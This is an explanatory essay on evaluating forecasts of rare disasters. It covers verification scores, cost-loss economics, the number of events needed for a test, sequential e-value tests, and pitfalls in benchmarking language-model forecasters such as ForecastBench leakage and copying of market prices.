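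Warnings can stop being useful even while the EDI stays stable. The forecaster in the last row of the table misses 84% of events. Both indices also approach 1 as false alarms disappear, so someone who gave one correct warning and missed the other 50 tornadoes would score almost perfectly. Evaluators should so publish the hit rate and frequency bias as well. *PARDIG* (2026), which estimates rainfall from satellite observations, reports frequency bias alongside a SEDI that stays above about 0.55 for rain of up to 25 mm an hour.

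### The cost-loss rule

None of these measures includes the cost of a warning or the damage from a miss. According to Murphy, Peirce may have been the first to analyse the economic value of forecasts, with a formula for the average profit per prediction.

The modern version is simple. Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss of L if the disaster comes. Someone who protects pays C whatever happens. Someone who doesn't loses L with probability p, or pL on average. Protection is cheaper on average when C < pL, so the rule is to act when

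p > C/L.

If protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100, the probability threshold for protecting is 1%. The table shows what happens when a forecaster states three times the true probability or a third of it.

| True chance | Average cost of the best choice | Extra cost if forecast is three times too high | Extra cost if forecast is three times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
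| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.9% | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A threefold error does harm only if it moves the forecast across the threshold. An overforecast can waste up to about 0.67 per case, when the true chance is just above a third of 1%, while an underforecast can cost up to 2, when the true chance is just below 3%. But the total depends on how many days have each true chance. With 300 days at 0.5% and 50 days at 2%, threefold overforecasting costs 150 in total and threefold underforecasting costs 50.

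For the same user, following Finley's forecasts would have cost 2,400, with 100 for protection and 2,300 for the 23 misses. Protecting every time would have cost 2,803. Never protecting would have cost the most, 51 × 100 = 5,100, even though always forecasting "no tornado" would have given the most correct forecasts.

Acting on Finley's forecasts cost less than either fixed policy for anyone whose C/L was between about 0.85% and 28%. The relative economic value of forecasts is how much they save compared with the better fixed policy, as a share of what perfect forecasts would save compared with that same policy. Zhao and colleagues note that, for yes-or-no forecasts, this value is highest when C/L equals the base rate, and that its maximum equals Peirce's score.

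If tornadoes became twice as common, the user with a 1% threshold should stop relying on Finley, even though his hit rate and Peirce's score would not change. Following his forecasts would now cost about 4,700, while protecting every time would still cost 2,803. The chance of a tornado after a "no tornado" forecast would have risen from 0.85% to 1.7%, which is above the threshold. An evaluator who monitored only measures that don't depend on the base rate would miss this change. A calibrated probability forecast would let the user see it and respond.

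### A proper score as an average over users

The Brier score can measure how much a forecast's errors cost, averaged over many users. In this model, protection costs a user t, an unprotected disaster costs 1, and the user buys protection when the forecast probability f is above t. These thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across users. If no disaster comes, everyone with a threshold below f has wasted t, which averages ∫₀ᶠ t dt = f²/2 over all users. If one does come, everyone with a threshold above f has lost 1 − t more than they would have with perfect foresight, which averages (1 − f)²/2. In both cases, the average extra cost is half the Brier score.

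Choosing a score therefore means choosing which users matter. When the true chance is 2%, a forecast of 0.67% adds 1 unit to the expected loss of a user with a 1% threshold, and a forecast of 6% adds nothing. Yet the 6% forecast has the worse expected Brier and log scores. An evaluator who knows the users' thresholds can choose a score from the beta family that puts most of its weight on those thresholds, or add up the users' losses directly.

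### False alarms and ruinous losses

The cost-loss rule treats each warning as separate, but people remember false alarms. Stephenson illustrates this with the boy who cried wolf, whose neighbours had stopped believing him by the time a wolf came. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who warns whenever the probability reaches 1% may give dozens of false alarms for every hit.

Suppose a district has 20 days with a 10% chance of disaster and 100 days with a 1.5% chance, and protection again costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100. If officials warn only on the 20 days and 90% of people respond, the average saving per person is 20 × 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 162. Warning on all 120 days would save 230 if everyone responded. But if the extra false alarms cut the response below about 70%, warning on all 120 days saves less than warning on only 20. The right cut-off for a public warning can therefore be higher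 than C/L, which is 1% here, and officials need data on how people respond to find it.

The rule minimizes average cost, so it can expose people to losses they can't absorb. On 100 independent days with a 0.9% chance of disaster, someone following the rule never protects and saves 10 on average compared with protecting every day. But that person has about a 60% chance of suffering at least one disaster. An organisation that can absorb many such losses may accept this, but a family that would lose its home may not. For example, a household that has savings of 120 and values each doubling of its wealth equally (logarithmic utility) should protect once the chance of disaster reaches about 0.47%, instead of 1%. Insurance helps if losses are independent, but one fire or flood can hit thousands of policyholders at once.

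### Judging risk levels by workload

Some fire services use a scale of risk levels instead of probabilities. In *Risk Is Not the Target* (July 2026), Caron, Guyeux and colleagues proposed judging such scales by whether firefighters' workload rises with each level. They object to scoring risk as the probability of an event because fire services need to know how much work to expect, which the probability of at least one fire doesn't show. They also argue that whether a fire occurs depends partly on chance and prevention, so the outcome isn't a reliable measure of the underlying danger.

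Their method estimates the average workload at each level from 0 to 4, after allowing for differences between zones and dates. For steps of k levels, the score is

(MED + MIN)/2 − NEG × (1 + VIOL),

where MED is the median change in workload, MIN the worst change, VIOL the share of steps on which workload falls, and NEG the average size of those falls.

Caron and colleagues tested the method on six zones of the Alpes-Maritimes, in south-eastern France, from 7 July to 25 September 2023. The local expert index, the DFE, predicted the fire-count category poorly, missing by 1.36 levels on average, compared with 0.31 for a neural network. But the number of fires generally rose with the DFE level across the whole scale. The neural network rarely used the highest levels, so they couldn't test its largest steps.

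Their criticism is fair for measures such as F1 and the threat score. In *Extreme-value forest fire prediction*, published earlier in 2026, Caron, Noura and colleagues had themselves judged a five-level scale largely by the threat score, which they called IoU. They found that performance remained limited for the rarest events. But proper scores already allow for chance, since a 2% forecast isn't counted as wrong whenever no fire follows. Evaluators can also ask for a probability distribution of the number of fires or crews and score it with the CRPS, instead of reducing workload to a yes-or-no event.

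The workload test also has problems when conditions change. If the workload doubles at every level, the score doubles too, even though the scale is no better at identifying danger. Because the method removes differences between dates, raising all six zones to level 4 on a dangerous day does not improve an index's score.

The test can also be circular. Caron and colleagues acknowledge that officials send more resources when the DFE is high, so the number of units deployed rises with the DFE partly by design. *Point process modeling of wildfire hazard in Los Angeles County, California* (2011) warned that officials' use of danger ratings can distort the relation between the ratings and fires. It mentioned the alternative of assessing whether staffing decisions based on a rating are cost-effective. Cost-effectiveness is harder to measure but closer to what a fire service needs to know.

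### False alarms on whole maps

A model can do well on selected samples and still give too many false alarms in daily use, as at Lac La Biche. Alvi, Costa Saura and Epicoco (2026) tested this in *Not a fragment, but the whole* with four neural networks for Greece and neighbouring areas. On selected samples, with about two cases without fire for each fire, the network that also used the previous nine days of data had the lowest F1, 0.80 against 0.82–0.83 for the others. On complete maps for the 2020 and 2021 fire seasons, the same network caught 92% of fires on the median day with fires, while the others caught 82–84%.

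To study false alarms, Alvi and colleagues picked six days without fires anywhere in the region and plotted how much of the map each model rated as dangerous. The network with the longer history generally gave lower ratings. Averaging the ratings from seven versions of that network, trained from different random starting points, generally lowered them further. Fewer false alarms would save money and reduce "alert fatigue", the loss of trust that follows repeated false alerts.

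But as Alvi and colleagues point out, there may have been real danger even if no fire followed a high rating. A dry forest on a windy day may escape fire only because nobody drops a match. Testing models on days when nothing burned doesn't solve this problem, and it favours models that always give low ratings, which is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma. A fairer test would keep the complete maps but check calibration over every day of the season. If 2% of the cells rated at 2% burned, those ratings were well calibrated even though the other 98% of the cells didn't burn.

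## Deciding whether there have been enough events

Every test described so far becomes less reliable as events become fewer, and issuing more forecasts doesn't make up for it. Suppose the true daily chance of a fire is 2% and a forecaster says 1%. Each fire is twice as likely under the true rate as under the forecast, and each quiet day is 0.98/0.99 = 0.99 times as likely. One fire therefore counts for as much as 68 quiet days. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows by an average of

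0.02 × ln(2) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.003914

per day, which is the excess log score of the 1% forecast. An evaluator who wants a likelihood ratio of 20 needs a total of ln(20) = 2.996, which takes about 765 days. If the true rate is 0.2% and the forecast 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 7,700 days. The second test needs ten times as many forecasts, but both contain about 15 fires.

Those figures are averages. A record of 765 days reaches a ratio of 20 only if it has at least 16 fires, which happens a little less than half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching that ratio, the evaluator should plan for about 1,600 days and 32 fires.

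The number of events needed depends mainly on the size of the error. If a rare event is r times as likely as the forecaster says, reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 against the forecast takes about 3/(ln r − 1 + 1/r) events. If the forecast is r times too high, it takes about 3/(r − 1 − ln r).

| Size of the error | Events needed if the forecast is too low | Events needed if it is too high |
|---|---|---|
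| 1.2 times | 191 | 169 |
| 1.5 times | 42 | 32 |
| 2 times | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 0.4 |

A handful of fires can reveal a tenfold error, but no district will have enough large fires in a decade to reveal a 20% error.

### Showing that one forecaster is better

It takes more events to show that one forecaster beats another than to show that a forecast is wrong. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculated the numbers for a benchmark in which AI agents forecast questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They define an agent's edge as the market's Brier score minus the agent's. If the true chance of an event is q, the market says b and the agent says p, the edge on one question has a variance of 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². To detect an average edge of α with 80% power in a one-sided 5% test, the number of questions must be at least

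n = (2.487/α)² × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

The paper assumes that events have a 50% chance and that agents typically differ from the market by 15 percentage points. Under these assumptions, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 questions, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392. In the paper's simulation of 350 questions, the best agents beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, and none of these leads was statistically significant. The paper has no results from real agents yet.

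The figure of 350 doesn't apply to disasters. If the true chance is 2%, the agent forecasts 2% and the market forecast is 1%, the edge is only 0.0001. The formula then gives about 4,850 questions, with 97 events among them. The first calculation needed only 15 events because it only had to rule out a true chance of 1%. On the Brier score, 1% is the better forecast whenever the true chance is below 1.5%, so the evaluator now has to rule out all of those values.

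Questions on which the two forecasters agree add nothing to the comparison. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only questions on which the agent clearly disagrees with the market. This is legitimate as long as the evaluator selects questions by the forecasts and not by the outcomes, but it measures skill only on the disputed questions.

### Records with no events

If no event has occurred in n independent cases, the highest rate still plausible at the 95% level is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/n when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

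A record with no events can discredit high forecasts but gives little support to low ones. Suppose a system forecasts a 0.1% chance of fire on each of 300 days, and no fire follows. The 95% upper bound on the daily rate is 3/300, or 1%, so the true rate could be ten times the forecast. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 days without a fire, or more than eight years. If the system had forecast 2% every day, the same record would be strong evidence against it, because 300 days without a fire would have a probability of only 0.2%.

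The upper bound isn't an estimate of the risk, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a cautious estimate can lead to bad decisions later. For example, one flood shelter may have flooded on 2 of 400 wet days (0.5%), while another has stayed dry on all 100 of its wet days. A planner who uses the upper bound of 3% as the second shelter's risk will send people to the first, although the second may well be safer.

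The paper recommends starting from a prior, a probability distribution for the rate based on what is known from elsewhere. Priors meant to be neutral can give different estimates. After 300 days without a fire, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives a daily rate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.17%. If similar districts suggest a prior equivalent to seeing 2 fires in 1,000 days, the estimate is 2/1,300, or 0.15%. This estimate uses more information, but it depends on the other districts being similar and on their records still describing current conditions.

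### Fires that share a cause

These calculations assume that cases are independent, but fires and storms are not. A single drought can cause a dozen fires, and one stalled weather pattern can send several storms across the same coast in two weeks. A model that forecasts the pattern correctly may get all the storms right for the same reason, so its success is closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

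Suppose a district had 30 large fires in ten seasons, with yearly counts of 0, 1, 0, 12, 1, 0, 2, 0, 14 and 0. If the fires were independent, the standard error of the total would be about √30, or 5.5. To allow for dependence, an evaluator can draw ten whole seasons at random with replacement, keeping each season's forecasts and outcomes together, compute the result, and repeat this thousands of times. The standard error of the total is then 16, almost three times as large, so the 30 fires give about as much information on the fire rate as 3 or 4 independent ones. In 11% of the resamples, neither of the two worst seasons appears, and the total averages only 5.

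The same method works for score differences between forecasters. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend a version of it for prediction markets, where several questions may depend on one election. But ten seasons are too few for a reliable interval, and resampling can't produce a season worse than any in the record. Resampling also treats early and late seasons as interchangeable, which is wrong if the climate is changing. If droughts last several years, the evaluator should resample blocks of years.

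### Pooling regions

Since a longer record brings in outdated conditions, as with the window for a baseline, evaluators often look for more events in other regions. How much this helps depends on how far the regions' results move together. If N equally informative regions all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent regions. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 regions are worth 4.2 and 100 regions are worth 4.8. However many the evaluator adds, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ, or 5.

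Fires in distant regions are less correlated, but the regions are also less alike. Pooling them assumes that the forecaster makes the same kind of error everywhere, so that fires follow a 2% forecast as often in Portugal as in Alberta. With two or three fires per region, a test will usually miss even large differences between regions.

Partial pooling combines a region's own record with the record across all regions. Suppose forecasts imply 2 fires in one region, where none occur, and 40 across all regions, where 60 occur. The evaluator would multiply the region's forecasts by zero based on its own record, or by 1.5 based on the pooled record. If the evaluator gives the pooled result the weight of 10 forecast fires, the combined factor is (0 + 15)/(2 + 10), or 1.25. The right weight depends on how much regions really differ, which is also hard to estimate from few events.

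### Checking results as they arrive

In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed the prequential principle, named from "predictive" and "sequential". It holds that an evaluation should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes that followed, not on how the forecaster arrived at its numbers or what it would have forecast in other circumstances. The principle suits AI systems because their workings are hard to inspect and developers may update them during the test.

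An evaluator who follows results as they arrive will be tempted to stop once the evidence looks strong, and ordinary significance tests don't account for this. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) simulated 600 forecasts from two equally good forecasters. Testing at the 5% level after 150, 300, 450 and 600 forecasts, and stopping at the first significant result, wrongly found a difference 12% of the time.

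They propose using e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. You can think of it as the money a sceptic has after betting 1 unit against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the chance that the sceptic's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance of a fire each day and a sceptic thinks the chance is 2%. Each day the sceptic bets all their money. The bet multiplies it by 0.02/0.01 = 2 if there is a fire and by 0.98/0.99 = 0.9899 if there isn't. If the forecaster is right, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.9899 = 1, so the bet is fair.

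| Day | Fires so far | Sceptic's money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 101 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 300 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 649 | 13 | 12.9 |
| 650 | 14 | 25.7 |

On day 650 the sceptic's money passes 20, and the evaluator can reject the 1% forecasts at the 5% level even though they hadn't planned to stop then. The money equals the likelihood ratio from the first calculation, so the betting test still needs about 15 fires.

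The sceptic also has to choose a good alternative. A sceptic who bet on 10% when the truth was 2% would typically have less than 1% of the money left after 100 days, even though the 1% forecast was too low. Spreading the money over several alternatives reduces this risk.

To test whether 2% is a better forecast than 1% on the Brier score, Henzi and Ziegel's method replaces 1% in the bet with the midpoint, 1.5%. The money then grows much more slowly, and reaching 20 takes about 3,900 days and 78 fires. In general, e-values detect real differences less often than tests with a sample size fixed in advance. But the two approaches mostly led to the same conclusions in Henzi and Ziegel's comparison of rain forecasts at four airports.

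The hypothesis in the example is that the chance of a fire is 1% each day, whatever happened on earlier days. If fires cluster, the sceptic may win even though the long-run rate is 1%, because the forecaster should have raised the forecast after the first fire. On a map, neighbouring cells may burn together, so averaging a single day's bets across cells is safer than multiplying them.

### When the forecaster or the world changes midway

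A sequential test can reject a forecaster on evidence that no longer applies. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, tested wind forecasts for Schwerin in Germany from 2009 to early 2014. Their method used past errors to choose bets against the forecasts. By the end of 2011 the e-value had passed 10 million, which is overwhelming evidence of miscalibration. Then the bias reversed, the bets started losing, and the e-value fell almost to zero. The forecasts looked close to calibrated in a chart of all the outcomes together because the two biases cancelled.

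The rejection in 2011 was still valid, since calibrated forecasts would have had at most a 1 in 10 million chance of ever producing an e-value that high. The e-value later fell because the errors no longer resembled those the method was betting on, not because the forecasts had become calibrated. Evaluators should therefore plot the e-value over time and investigate when it changes direction.

Tests that compare two forecasters behave similarly. Henzi and Ziegel test the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as a second at every step. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, point out that rejecting this hypothesis may mean little. If the second forecaster is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on all other days, a powerful test will correctly reject the hypothesis, but a careless reader may conclude that the second forecaster is better overall.

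Choe and Ramdas instead test the average difference up to each point in time, without assuming that the world is stable. They also give a range for this difference that is valid at all times simultaneously. In one of their simulations, the better forecaster changes after 6,000 of 10,000 rounds. Evidence for the first forecaster grows until then and later falls below its starting value. Someone who stopped at round 5,000 would correctly conclude that the first forecaster had done better so far, but would choose the worse forecaster for the rounds after 6,000.

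A long record of accurate forecasts can also delay the detection of a new problem. If the 1% forecasts are right for 3,000 days, the sceptic will typically have lost nearly everything. If the true chance then doubles, the sceptic will need about 3,200 more days to reach 20 times the starting total. The sceptic could instead divide the money into ten equal parts and start betting a new part every year. A part first bet when the change comes has to grow 200-fold to reach the same total, which takes about 1,350 days, or nearly four years.

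### Events that may never occur

For some disasters, an evaluator would learn almost nothing even from a perfect test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, the median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a chance of 1%, and the median expert gave it 6%. Nobody will be left to score the forecasts if humanity goes extinct, and if it survives until 2100, that outcome will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05.

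*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a field with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Indirect checks can still expose some bad forecasters.

**Precursor events** are more common events that tend to come before the disaster, such as a levee nearly overflowing or a new virus spreading between people. Suppose a forecaster gives a precursor a 5% chance each year and says that 2% of precursors lead to disaster, which makes the yearly risk 0.1%. If three precursors occur in ten years, the 5% is probably too low, because there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing that many if it were correct. But if none of the three leads to disaster, the 2% remains almost untested. It could be 20%, which would make the risk ten times as high. Disasters can also happen without these precursors, and the share of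 precursors that lead to disaster may change as defences improve or decay.

**Coherence checks** test whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. Giving a disaster a 1% chance in each of the next ten years, assuming it hasn't happened before, implies a 9.6% chance over the decade. If the same forecaster says 2% for the decade, the evaluator can tell immediately that at least one of the numbers is wrong. But bad forecasts can easily be coherent. Forecasts of 0.1% a year and 1% for the decade are consistent with each other, and so are forecasts of 5% a year and 40% for the decade.

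**Reciprocal scoring** rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with strong records into two independent teams and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. In a randomised experiment on questions with known answers, these forecasters were as accurate as others paid under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 US policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19, an effect that nobody can observe directly.

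The method works only if trying to find the truth is the best way to predict the other team. Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three people who forecast pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one person will do the serious work, and expects serious work to lead to the same answer, this is true only of 500 million.

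Forecasters also have a reason to ignore evidence that the other team lacks. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Larger teams don't correct a bias that both teams share, because the method rewards anyone who reproduces it.

Reciprocal scoring can identify forecasters who haven't understood what informed people believe. The extinction tournament used it for questions too distant to resolve. The method relies on the assumption that careful work leads to one answer, which looks doubtful for these questions because the experts and superforecasters still disagreed by a factor of six after months of discussion. Members of both groups could have earned excellent scores by predicting each other's answers perfectly, even though at least one group's median must be far from the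 true risk.

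## Judging language models that forecast world events

Language models can give a probability for almost any event that can be described in words, such as a dam failing or a new epidemic starting this year. Evaluators can apply the same steps to them as to weather and fire models. But evaluators can easily overestimate language models' skill, because the models' training data covers much of the past and the models can often copy other people's forecasts.

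### How ForecastBench works

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates using sources such as ACLED, a database of armed conflict, and FRED, a collection of US economic data. The other half are market questions from four platforms where crowds forecast or bet on events: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. For each market question, forecasters can see the crowd's probability as it stood ten days before their own forecasts are due.

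Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out from the benchmark's public code what a score on the market questions means. The adjusted score is a forecaster's Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the due date, so a negative number means that the forecaster beat the market. The 39 superforecasters who took part in July 2024 had a Brier score of 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that have since been resolved. The market's score was 0.1003, which gives them an adjusted score of −0.0173. ForecastBench then converts this to an index on which higher is better:

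index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)),

where C is the market's average Brier score over all the market questions. In August 2026 C was 0.0769, so the superforecasters' index was 75.6.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs ForecastBench, found that some AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, compared with values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. On the market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

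These p-values mean the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the accuracy is equal. On the market questions, Dominus gives Cassi's system an adjusted score of −0.0220, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The superforecasters' interval runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. If the two errors are independent, Cassi's system could be from 0.029 better than the superforecasters to 0.020 worse. That 0.020 deficit would exceed the superforecasters' lead over the market. Confirming a true difference equal to the observed 0.0047 would take about 43 times as many questions.

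### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, points out that the human forecasts came from a single exercise in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. They normally work in teams and revise their forecasts, and randomised trials found that teams do better. FRI acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

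The adjusted score partly addresses this objection, because it compares every forecaster with the market on the same questions. But scores from different years are comparable only if the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If markets have improved, perhaps because traders now use AI, the same lead over the market is more impressive today. The published index can also change when a forecaster's performance does not. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although neither their forecasts nor their adjusted score had changed. The index fell because the newer questions were harder for the market, which raised C.

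In July FRI announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace the old baseline. Good Judgment expects a similar exercise to "merely reset the clock" and would prefer an ongoing competition in which people can update their forecasts.

The second objection concerns the mix of questions. FRI considers the market questions a better test of judgment because many are about novel, one-off events. But its examples include whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, which Good Judgment considers effectively a dataset question. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports similar doubts among superforecasters in an FRI survey. Some said that AI systems have an advantage on weather, sports and finance because they can process more data. One noted that with enough attempts, some system would pass the human score by chance.

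The humans and the AI systems also answered different questions. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%, so either group could have had an advantage from its mix of questions. But correcting for this difference changes the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

The third objection is that AI systems may copy the market. An earlier FRI post reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. When FRI ran its own baseline models without the price, their median index was 51.5, barely above the 50 that a constant forecast of 50% would score. With the price, their median was 68.1, slightly below the 70.9 they would have scored by submitting the price unchanged.

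Dominus tested 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, against the market. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. The test used the market price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompt, so an entrant could have improved on the earlier price and still failed the test.

Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers the uncorrected values fair because other people had singled out these two before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose before the outcomes were known. But FRI singled out Cassi's system because it ranked first on results that overlap with those in the test, so its p-value is probably too low.

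The superforecasters saw the market prices too, and using them makes sense if the aim is a good forecast. But most disasters have no market price to copy, because nobody runs a market on whether a particular dam will fail. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. The system could be much worse at questions without a market.

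### Rare events in an average score

Even if a language model were proven to match superforecasters on ForecastBench, it could still forecast disasters badly. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's questions concern events with a true chance of 1%, and a model gives each of them 10%. This tenfold error raises its average Brier score by only 0.05 × 0.09², or about 0.0004. The margin of error on the superforecasters' market score is about 40 times as large.

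The topics also differ greatly from those a disaster agency handles. In a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, half came from the conflict database and only 98 were about the environment or energy.

ForecastBench may still contain useful evidence about unlikely events. According to Dominus, half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which would be about 1,500 questions in a pool of about 3,000. If the unlikely outcome has an average chance of 2%, it would happen in about 30 of them, enough to detect forecast probabilities that are wrong by a factor of two. Evaluators could score these questions separately, and selecting them by price would be fair because forecasters know the price in advance. But the questions mix sports, elections and wars, so a good result might not apply to floods.

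### How backtests leak answers

Live tests are slow, so developers often use backtests, in which a model is meant to forecast past events without access to their outcomes. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the outcomes can leak.

The way questions are chosen can reveal their answers. If someone in 2023 picks only questions that have already been resolved, and one of them is whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be yes, because a "no" couldn't be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had this flaw, and at least 10% in another. Evaluators can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

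Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because the news rarely covers what didn't happen. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a named street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so its wording suggests that the answer is yes. Simple classifiers that looked for such clues got over 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions right. Disaster questions written this way would be even easier to guess, since a very specific question about a fire near a small town would usually mean there had been one.

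Search engines can also leak later information, even when the evaluator restricts results to earlier dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize using only pages from before the October announcement. One result, dated January 2024, mentioned the prize. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, probably because the search engine's ranking reflected the institute's later fame. A fixed archive of dated documents avoids the first problem. Avoiding the second also requires an older or simpler search method.

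A model's stated training cutoff is only a rough guide to what its training data covers. One version of GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff and responded that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a November visit. Testing only on events after the model's release is safer.

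Small leaks matter more when events are rare. Suppose a backtest has 1,000 questions and 10 of the events happen. A model that gives every question the 1% base rate has a total log score of about 81 bits. If it had access to reports of two of the events and gives those two 100%, its total falls by about 13 bits, a skill of 16%. The forecaster described earlier that placed four fifths of the fires in a tenth of the map had a skill of 17%. An evaluator who saw only the scores would find it hard to tell real skill from two leaked answers.

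### Gambling on a shared cause

A benchmark can also reward forecasters for gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who, in September 2024, answers many questions about 2025, most of which depend on who wins the US presidential election. A forecaster who treats one result as certain has a better chance of coming first than one who honestly allows for both, but scores very badly if the other candidate wins. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning.

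A forecaster who gambles on rare disasters usually does best by betting that none will happen. Suppose a benchmark asks whether each of 20 districts will have a large fire. There is a 10% chance of a severe drought, which would give each district a 30% chance of a fire. Without a drought, each has a 1% chance. The honest forecast for each district is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%. The table compares the log score of this forecast with the scores of two gambles, assuming that fires are independent once we know whether there is a drought.

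| Forecaster | Forecast for each district | Share of years with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes no drought | 1% | 74% |
| Honest | 3.9% | 17% |
| Assumes a drought | 30% | 10% |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score, 0.7 bits a year better than the first gambler's, but comes first in only one year in six. Proper scoring rules reward honesty on average, but a prize for first place creates a different incentive. If developers submit many models with different biases, the one whose bias suits that year will probably come first, even if nobody cheats. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that one shared cause can't determine the whole result.

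### Rare events in simulated worlds

Simulations avoid many of these problems, because an evaluator can create new worlds whose outcomes no model has read about. Lee and colleagues used this approach in ForecastBench-Sim, in which 24 language models overestimated the chance of rare events in the city game Micropolis, including nuclear meltdowns and repeated earthquakes. They also used FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete. They paused eight games at turn 60, gave the models a written report on each, and replayed each game 1,000 times up to turn 210. The models had to forecast, for example, whether a civilization would be eliminated or split in a civil war.

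The base rate in the table is the average true probability of the same kind of question in the other cities or games.

| | Micropolis | FreeCiv |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-event questions (true chance up to 5%) | 940 | 300 |
| Average true chance | 1.5% | 2% |
| Models' average forecasts | 5–30% | 13–34% |
| Models that beat a constant 5% | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Models that beat the base rate on rare events | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
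| Models that beat the base rate on events with a 5–95% chance | 17 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Language models seem to exaggerate rare risks partly because of how the questions were selected. In Micropolis, though, more capable models did exaggerate less.

Lee and colleagues selected rare events by their true probability, before drawing any outcomes. This avoids the usual forecaster's dilemma but still puts a forecaster with partial information at a disadvantage. Suppose a meltdown has a 1% chance in one kind of city and a 9% chance in another, and the reports on both look identical. If the two kinds are equally common, the right forecast is 5%. A test limited to events with a true chance of 5% or less keeps only the first kind, so the right forecast looks five times too high, and a forecaster who always said 1% would look perfect. Over both kinds of city, that forecaster's excess log score would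 be 0.087 bits, worse than the 0.028 bits for one who always said 5%.

The FreeCiv results suggest that this effect is large. The rare events had an average true chance of 2%, but their base rate averaged 17% because it included similar questions from other games where the event was likely. The models' forecasts averaged 21%, only slightly above the base rate.

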